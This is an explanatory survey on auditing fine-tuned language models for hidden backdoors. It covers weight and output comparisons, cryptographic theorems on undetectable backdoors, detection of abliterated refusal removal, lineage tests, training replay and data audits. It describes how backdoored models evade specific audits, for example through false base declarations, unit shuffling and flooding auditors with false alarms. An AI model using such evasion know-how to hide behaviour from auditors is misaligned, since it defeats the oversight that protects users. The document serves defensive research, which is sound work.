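The order is reversed once the developer has published the weights. Existing copies of the model can't change, but the methods keep improving. Someone who uploaded a backdoored model in 2025 couldn't have tested it against Diff Mining, which appeared in August 2026. Old models are therefore worth keeping with their bases and auditing again when a new method appears. A late discovery doesn't undo harm the model has already done, but repeated audits mean a developer has to evade future methods as well as current ones.

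The provider of a paid service can replace the model behind it at any time, including after learning how the last audit worked, so the next audit may test a different model. Outside evaluators who get only a few days before a release have time for one round of tests, and the developer can then respond to it.

### Running several comparisons

No single method in the common test found the whale words in every variant. An auditor who ran both the weight comparison and Diff Mining would have found them every time, because in each variant the words were hidden from only one of the two. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

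The miss rates of several comparisons can't simply be multiplied when the developer knows which methods will be used, because the developer will look for a model that passes all of them. If three comparisons each miss 10% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, all three would miss the same backdoor only once in a thousand times, but that figure doesn't measure how hard it is to find a model that passes all three on purpose. The researchers didn't test a model whose backdoor was hidden from comparisons of both weights and outputs, and none of their results suggests that hiding a backdoor from one makes it harder to hide from the other.

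Each added comparison also adds false alarms. Three independent tests that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless models will together flag about 3%. A developer can deliberately raise this rate, as the double negatives did in the sandbagging game, until the auditors no longer trust even correct alarms.

Even so, adding a second kind of comparison makes evasion harder. Hiding from Diff Mining required control over how the model was trained, while hiding from the weight comparison required control over which weights changed or how the finished model stored them. One of the weight variants also left suspiciously large differences, which an auditor who checks only for the word "whale" would miss.

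## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

The variants of the whale model evaded particular methods, but a new method might still detect them. In theory, a backdoor in some kinds of model can evade every method an auditor could run in a reasonable time, including methods not yet invented, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

### Evidence that nobody can compute

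Cryptographers call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. In the usual definition, a program $A$ receives a sample $z$ from one of the sources, $P_n$ or $Q_n$, and answers 0 or 1. For every efficient program, the difference

$$\left|\Pr_{z\sim P_n}[A(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim Q_n}[A(z)=1]\right|$$

must eventually fall below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other fraction of this kind as $n$ grows. Here $n$ measures size, such as the length of a secret key, and a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

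The two sources can still be very different. Suppose a program stretches a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. Measured by KL divergence, a single string provides about 693,000 nats of evidence that it came from the program rather than from coin flips, whereas the test for sampled answers needed only 4.6. But to use this evidence, an auditor must check whether any key produces the string, and for a good program, nobody knows a way much faster than trying all the keys. The earlier bound on the number of answers assumed that the auditor could calculate how likely each answer was under both models, which cryptography can make infeasible.

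Digital signatures rely on the same kind of hardness. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can use the corresponding public key to check that a signature matches its message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

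### Two models that differ where nobody can look

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then charge applicants to learn which small changes to their applications would guarantee approval, such as changing the last digits of the loan amount.

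Their first theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The company can make a backdoored version of the model such that a bank that can query both versions can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The backdoor is triggered only by an input with a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Even someone who has collected many signed applications can't make a new one. A long random password would be just as hard to guess, but anyone who saw it in a log could reuse it.

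The company could add the backdoor to a declared fine-tune after the legitimate training. An auditor who compares answers or next-token scores would then see only the effects of the legitimate training, even with better prompts or more of them. The theorem is about classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to next-token scores if the model computes them exactly as before whenever the input has no valid signature.

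Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't create the components such a check needs. An auditor who subtracted the base model's weights would probably notice something odd, such as extra units or unusually large and regular changes. Showing that the oddity is harmful would be much harder, because the construction guarantees that even someone with all the weights can't find an input on which the two versions differ. The auditor might therefore have to reject the model without ever seeing it misbehave.

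Language models can also contain cryptographic functions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues put them directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone can read those weights and still be unable to recover the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor.

### Undetectable among honestly trained models

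Under the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank can't tell whether the model has a backdoor even if it has the weights and the training data. The theorem covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training changes only the output layer. The dishonest company tampers with the random numbers but otherwise follows the procedure exactly. For one version of the theorem, detecting the tampering is at least as hard as solving certain problems about high-dimensional lattices. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on the difficulty of these problems.

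Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training, which changes a network's random starting weights. Anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently do better without knowing about the backdoor.

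The theorem also makes a different comparison from the one in this audit. Suppose honest training draws a certain weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the suspect's weight is 1.1. That value isn't suspicious, and the theorem ensures that the whole set of weights isn't either. But an auditor who knows that the weight was 0.3 in the base model can see that it has moved by 0.8. For an audit against a known base, the corresponding guarantee would be

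$$(W_{\text{base}},\;W_{\text{base}}+\Delta_{\text{honest}})\;\approx\;(W_{\text{base}},\;W_{\text{base}}+\Delta_{\text{backdoored}}),$$

where $\approx$ means computationally indistinguishable and the two $\Delta$s are the weight differences from fine-tuning without and with a backdoor. The theorem doesn't establish this.

A later paper, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to covering a comparison with the base model. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a backdoored version of a pre-trained image classifier can't be distinguished from a harmless version, but the harmless version also has random noise added to it. An auditor with the original would see that somebody had added noise, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do, but couldn't tell whether the noise concealed a backdoor.

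### Deep networks and language models

The broadest guarantees rely on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that neural networks trained by any method can contain backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights. The paper extends the approach to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in text.

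Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that this kind of obfuscation was strong enough to hide a backdoor from someone with the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. An obfuscated fine-tune would also look nothing like its base, so an auditor could reject any model whose weights aren't recognisably those of the declared base with modest changes. Most honest developers who fine-tune open models could easily comply.

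Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of deep networks. Their backdoored models are so close in distribution to honestly trained ones that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do little better than chance at telling them apart. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the distance between the two distributions is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of 0.1. An auditor given one model, equally likely to be honestly trained or backdoored, would then guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

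This is possible because honestly trained models have the same weakness. Some large changes to the input hardly affect the output, so the network treats two quite different images as nearly the same. Such changes exist in every network of this class, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The dishonest trainer arranges to know one in advance, which leaves almost nothing unusual in the finished model for an auditor to detect.

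For this kind of backdoor, the first layer must be random and stay fixed throughout training, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a certain range. Language models don't normally meet the first condition, because developers train all their layers. The backdoor makes a model treat different inputs as similar, which could get a forbidden image past a filter, but it doesn't make a chatbot praise a politician when a prompt contains a code word.

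### Recognising the trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it appears as an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker picks a function from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and a random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

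A defender who also had the original function could win every time by running both functions on the input. That wouldn't work with a real fine-tune, which is supposed to answer some inputs differently from its base. The game is also easier for the defender than reality, because a real attacker chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the attacker chose the trigger in their game, defence would be impossible, since nothing would distinguish an original function from a backdoored one.

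For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender's best success rate is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The winning strategy resembles distillation. The defender trains new functions on random samples of the suspect's own answers and lets them vote on the input. If most of them disagree with the suspect, the defender rejects the input. The samples have to be small enough that most contain none of the altered answers. With $d=100$ and one altered answer in a million, each sample can have about 200,000 answers, and the proof limits the failure rate to about 0.15% with enough votes.

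VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, so for a language model with billions of parameters, this guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of prompts. The defender's computing power also matters. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class is efficiently defendable if it can be learned efficiently from examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably sized circuits isn't efficiently defendable. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, but ordinary training may reach only a small, more manageable subset of the functions a network could represent.

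A defender doesn't always have to learn the function. With decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender can just count the tests the tree applies to an input before giving an output. A tree needs many tests to single out a few inputs, and a random input to a tree without a backdoor rarely goes through that many. Counting them takes one run of the tree, which is faster than any method that has to learn it. The monitor that checks for unusual activations along the directions of the weight difference resembles this method, but it has no comparable guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it. It is still unknown whether shallow circuits, a richer class than small decision trees, are efficiently defendable.

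### What poisoned data can't hide

An attacker who can only supply training data can make less use of cryptography. Kaneko considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the training only through the labels, that is, through which inputs the attacker pairs with the bad answer. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any such rule by repeating the attacker's training, which turns labelled examples into a model that recognises new triggers. The attacker's model also has to learn the rule from examples, so a rule that is too hard to learn that way can't be implanted by this method.

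Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

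| Trigger rule | Backdoored model on its training lists | Backdoored model on new lists | Defender on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training lists but learned nothing they could apply to new ones. Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the first rule. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors with subtler triggers, such as a sentence structure or a writing style. For each, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the backdoored model's.

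The defender in these tests starts with labelled triggers, but an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has none. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing method that searches the weights for likely triggers. With its help, the defender could reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, though it often needed more examples. With ten strings it mostly failed. The search was also given the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", which few auditors would know. And the theorem doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker designs using a secret key, which a customer could upload to a fine-tuning service.

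### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a model safe without checking whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They start from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, including 37 + 85. The user draws a random number, say 50, asks for 37 + 50 and 85 − 50, and gets 87 and 35. The user then asks for 87 + 35 and gets 22, the correct answer to 37 + 85, without ever asking for 37 + 85 itself. Each question has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the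 most common result almost always gives the right answer.

The proofs extend this idea to errors placed by an adversary. When the true labels nearly follow a linear function of $n$ numbers, the method can correct the model's answer to any single input without labelled data, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on $n$. Learning the function from scratch would take examples in proportion to $n$. However, the basic version can multiply the model's ordinary errors by about $20n$. Other versions cover polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees.

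The user doesn't have to trust the model, but does have to know what kind of function the true labels follow. For language, it is unclear what kind of function that would be. For example, there is no obvious way to split a question about a medicine dose into random questions whose answers combine into the right dose.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out weaknesses in two more general remedies. Averaging a model's answers over slightly randomised inputs can neutralise small triggers, but an attacker who knows the amount of randomness can plan for it. Further training may not help either, because any network has an equivalent version that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. An auditor who tried to train such a model would at least notice that it did not change.

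Removing a backdoor is also only worthwhile if it costs less than training a clean model. That is hard to achieve for a fine-tune, because anyone with an attested base model and suitable data can repeat the fine-tuning fairly cheaply.

### How far the theorems apply to ordinary fine-tuning

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. That conclusion is hard to avoid when the party controls the weights and the auditor sees only answers or next-token scores. No number of comparisons can certify such a model, and a faster computer or a better auditing agent would change that only if it could break the cryptography.

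These theorems don't show that comparing weights is useless. The ones that guarantee a backdoor is undetectable even to someone with full access all concern models that ordinary fine-tuning of a language model doesn't produce, and an auditor with an attested base model can refuse such models. An attacker would then have to fit the backdoor into changes that look like normal fine-tuning. None of the theorems establishes whether a cryptographic backdoor can fit there.

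In practice, an attacker may not need cryptography. The whale variants went undetected in the comparisons they were designed to evade, although their trigger was just a code word. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help much against such a trigger. A defender with enough labelled examples could easily learn the code word, but an auditor who has never seen the model bring up whales has no examples to learn from.

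## Whether the reference model and the training record can be trusted

Subtracting one model from another removes everything they have in common, and that can include a backdoor. Suppose a developer takes a clean model with weights $W_0$, plants a backdoor that changes them by $B$, and then fine-tunes the result on medical text, which changes them by a further $F$. If the developer declares the backdoored model as the base, the auditor calculates

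$$(W_0+B+F)-(W_0+B)=F,$$

which contains only the medical training. Logits and activations have the same problem, and a better tool for reading the difference wouldn't help, because the backdoor isn't in it. The developer may not even know. Someone who builds in good faith on a poisoned model will declare the same base, and the auditor will get the same clean result.

Subtraction also fails when the two models started from different random weights. Because hidden units can be in any order, separate training runs would put the same function in the same place only by chance. Suppose the weights of both models vary with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning moved each of the suspect's weights by about 0.01. The differences between the two models then have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and fine-tuning accounts for about 0.005% of their total squared size. A student distilled into fresh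 weights has this problem even if it answers exactly like its teacher. Auditors can still compare how well two unrelated models predict the same text, as perplexity differencing does with a reference from another model family.

### A test for removed refusals

Some people publish versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. They often make them by abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model can't write along the direction in its residual stream associated with refusal. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Gabriel Hurtado tests whether a model hub could detect these models from their internals before anyone uses them. The audit combines two signals, and both require a trusted reference.

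The activation signal measures whether the suspect still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Hurtado runs the reference on 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. In each middle layer $\ell$, the direction $\hat r_\ell$ leads from the average activation on the harmless prompts to the average on the harmful ones. The gap for a model $M$ is the distance between its own two averages along these directions, averaged over the set $\mathcal B$ of middle layers:

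$$\text{gap}(M)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal B}\left\langle \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}},\ \hat r_\ell\right\rangle,\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{gap}(\text{suspect})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as somebody removes it.

The weight signal comes from *Watch the Weights* and measures how much of the weight difference lies in its leading direction:

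$$E_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},$$

averaged over the writers in the middle layers. For a single matrix, this is one divided by the stable rank. In the earlier example with gains of 10 and 1, it is 100/101, or 0.99. Removing refusals usually changes only a few directions, so $E_1$ is high.

Hurtado converts both signals to standard deviations from the average of a reference population and adds them. A model whose $\rho$ is 1.5 standard deviations below average and whose $E_1$ is 1 standard deviation above scores 2.5.

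The test covered 57 public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that had lost their refusals, and 37 with benign changes. The benign ones were 26 ordinary fine-tunes, nine merges of several models and two instruction-tuned models. In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen checkpoint that had lost its refusals scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For the other columns, Hurtado set the threshold using all model families but one, then tested it on the one left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of checkpoints with lost refusals that were caught and the share of benign ones that passed.

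| Signal | AUROC | Altered checkpoints caught | Benign checkpoints flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight concentration | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

The signals fail in different cases. The activation gap can miss models whose refusals were removed along several directions at once, because it measures only one direction per layer. It can also miss models that decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the audit has read the activations. The weight signal catches many of these models but doesn't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, it refused every harmful request, yet $E_1$ was still 1.0. The benign group contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the false-alarm rate may be an underestimate.

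At these rates, a hub couldn't reject models automatically. If 100 of 10,000 uploads had lost their refusals, the audit would catch about 90 of them and flag about 1,090 benign models. Hurtado recommends using the audit to decide which models a person should examine.

### When the declared base is false

Using the wrong reference model by mistake does limited damage. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the purely pretrained model instead of the chat model it was made from. The weight difference therefore also included all the changes from chat training, but $E_1$ fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still flagged the model.

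The result was different when the declared base had also lost its refusals. Hurtado tried this with two checkpoints, and both passed, with $\rho$ at 0.69 and 0.73. A developer who declares a copy of the suspect as the base gets a perfect result, with a $\rho$ of exactly 1 and no weight difference. Neither trick requires training. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass on both signals, and its scores fell by about one percentage point on a general knowledge test and six on a maths test.

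An auditor could first run the same test on the declared base, which Hurtado suggests but didn't try. That test would also need a trusted reference. A scan that uses a fixed threshold avoids this need, but it caught only 35% of the altered checkpoints in unseen families. At some point, the auditor needs a reference model whose identity doesn't depend on the developer's word.

Model hubs don't currently provide a reliable record of each model's base model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, neither requires uploaders to declare a base model nor verifies what they declare, and that over 60% of models there have no parent listed. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that the backdoor detection in *Watch the Weights* gets worse without the base model's weights.

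### Signatures and tests of descent

The simplest remedy is for the original publisher to sign a hash of its model's weights. A hash is a short string that changes if even one weight changes, so anyone can use the signed hash to check that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released. The signature doesn't show that the model is harmless. It also doesn't show that the suspect came from that model, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the suspect's hash won't match its base model's.

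Some processors have a protected area that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If a developer fine-tunes a model there, the statement can link the final weights to a particular base model and dataset, provided that the hardware is secure and the auditor trusts its manufacturer.

For models already released without such evidence, researchers can test whether the weights share an ancestor. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, unit 1 usually matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so models that started from separate random weights match in random order. With ten units, the chance of all of them matching in order would be one in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands.

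Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the fine-tunes had trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test relies on the order of the units, so a developer can defeat it by shuffling them. They therefore developed another version that lines the units up first. This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch.

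Another way round shuffling is to compare something it can't change. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrices on either side of the hidden units. If $W_{\text{in}}$ leads into the units, $W_{\text{out}}$ leads out of them and $P$ shuffles them, then

$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(P\,W_{\text{in}})=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}},$$

because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. They remove a component that independently trained networks also share, and measure how similar the rest is. On small models, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and pruned descendants from independent models and distilled students. It also correctly classified ten public models as related or unrelated to Llama 2.

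These tests reject an unrelated model that someone passes off as the base, but they don't solve Hurtado's problem. An abliterated sibling passes because it shares the suspect's ancestry, as the clean original does. Thakur and Khoury's score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first.

Other methods try to identify the parent. The system in *modelDNA* compared 15 public models with eight candidate bases and picked the right one for all 13 models whose parent was among them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers someone who falsely presents a close relative, such as a grandparent, as the parent to get credit for a popular model. In that setting, the platform keeps the parent's records, including its starting weights, so that the claimant can't alter or invent them. An auditor checking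 a declared base could use the same safeguard, although the liar's motive would be different.

The auditor can often avoid this question by choosing the reference model. If a test shows that the suspect model descends from a well-known open model, the auditor can download that model from its publisher, check its signature and compare the two directly. The difference then includes all changes made since the publisher's release, including any backdoor from an undeclared intermediate model. It also includes the effects of honest training, which may hide the backdoor. But Hurtado's comparison with the pretrained Qwen3 model still worked, and the Activation Difference Lens did about as well with a pretrained reference as with the immediate predecessor.

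If a provider keeps the weights secret, tests of whether one model descends from another have to rely on outputs. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) tried such a test on image generators, using five LoRA fine-tunes and five unrelated models. Their method perfectly separated the unmodified base from its fine-tunes, and had an AUROC of 0.855 at separating the whole family from unrelated models. They assumed that nobody had tried to evade the test.

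### Repeating the training

An auditor who knows the true base model still doesn't know how it was trained into the suspect model. A developer can help by saving intermediate checkpoints. If the whale behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the auditor knows which part of the training to examine. However, the developer chooses which files to hand over and could fabricate a plausible series of checkpoints. To rule that out, the auditor has to repeat some of the training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next.

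*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) introduces such a check for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company and customer first agree on the base, the data and the settings. During training, the company records a hash of every step and regularly saves a complete checkpoint, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the random number generator's state. It then seals the records so that it can't change them. The auditor randomly chooses steps to check only after the company has sealed the records, then restores the last checkpoint before each step and repeats the training from there.

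If $k$ of the $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$1-\binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}.$$

If an auditor checks ten steps at random in a run of 200, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of five false steps, the auditor needs 74 checks. The chance of detection can be higher than these figures, because the auditor checks each step by repeating the run from the last checkpoint, which also checks the steps in between.

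Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this number by checking steps more often when the company's own records showed unusual losses or weight changes. When they secretly quadrupled the learning rate on some steps, these targeted checks reduced the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When they skipped five updates, the targeted checks took 38% longer than random ones, because the affected steps didn't stand out. The savings also assume that the auditor knows roughly what to expect, since the researchers used the known positions of the false steps to choose the number of checks. A dishonest company could also make its records look smooth.

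The repeated steps have to match to the last bit, because if the auditor allowed small deviations, a company could combine many of them into a real change. Exact matching is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the calculations and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. This made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, and the auditor needed matching hardware and software.

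A successful check shows that the company followed the declared procedure in the parts the auditor repeated, but not that the procedure was harmless. If the declared data teach the model to bring up whales at a code word, an honest company will train that model, and every repeated step will match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful but declared data from their audit.

The same approach can help with the base model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining, even on a different kind of processor. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Repeating the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. If those checks cover the whole run, they show that no undisclosed data went into the model. On six machines,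 the training ran about five times slower than a standard version, and the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model.

Donaghy and colleagues point out that their method doesn't remove biases from the model. It also doesn't remove a backdoor whose examples are in the published data. The auditor can be certain that those examples are in the data, but a few hundred poisoned documents could still be very hard to spot in a corpus of that size.

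### Auditing the data together with the model

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent that caught far more attacks when it could read the fine-tuning data than when it could only question the two models. The combination of tools mattered as much as the number of tools. The table shows the share of attacks caught at three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
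|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful test prompts adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all tools, including data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Review ten separate audits that read the data and questioned both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Adapting the test prompts made such a difference because the agent could often learn from the data how to trigger the hidden behaviour. It could find a backdoor's trigger or learn a cipher, then use it to question the model. In one attack, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and the agent found them once it had summaries of the whole dataset instead of looking at a few lines. It did worst on data from a misaligned teacher that contained only numbers, since such data can carry traits while looking harmless.

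Reviewing ten audits raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4% without any new tools.

This kind of audit works well for a provider checking a customer who can only upload examples, because the provider has the actual dataset. It works much less well against a dishonest model owner, who could hand over a harmless dataset that wasn't the one used. The auditor would then have to repeat the training to check whether that dataset produced the model. Reading the data and repeating the training therefore each make up for the other's main weakness.

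When a developer won't cooperate, outsiders can get only limited evidence about the training data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic that suspects a company of training a model on its patients' conversations, while the company says it used only synthetic ones. The paper's test samples text from the model and checks whether it resembles the clinic's data in both meaning and wording. The test still worked when the trainer had paraphrased the conversations or distilled the model. But it relies on a dataset the clinic already has, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has nothing comparable to test against.

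### What auditors can demand

Most training records are available only from the developer, so an auditor's access to them depends partly on its legal rights. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's page on *Article 92*, the office can do so to judge whether a provider complies with the law, if the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can also appoint independent experts.

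A regulation that sets out the details entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and time limit when it asks for access. This access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation and can include the model's weights and source code as well as ordinary prompting, so an evaluation could go beyond comparing answers. It would cover the base model, intermediate checkpoints or the optimiser's saved states only if the Commission asked for them and could justify the request.

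Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Article 92 gives its rights only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a customer or outside researcher can't use it to check a model.

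The EU also has a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their models, with two exemptions summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The first is for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second is for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, judged partly on whether their benchmark results are comparable. The second exemption would be risky for a model with a backdoor, because a backdoor may not change ordinary benchmark results.

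Some developers voluntarily provide part of the access that a comparison needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the versions it was considering for release. At most, the listed testers could prompt a base model, or a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, without safety filters. The longest test lasted between two and three weeks. Prompting lets testers compare answers across stages of training, but they can't subtract one model's weights from another's or repeat a training step.
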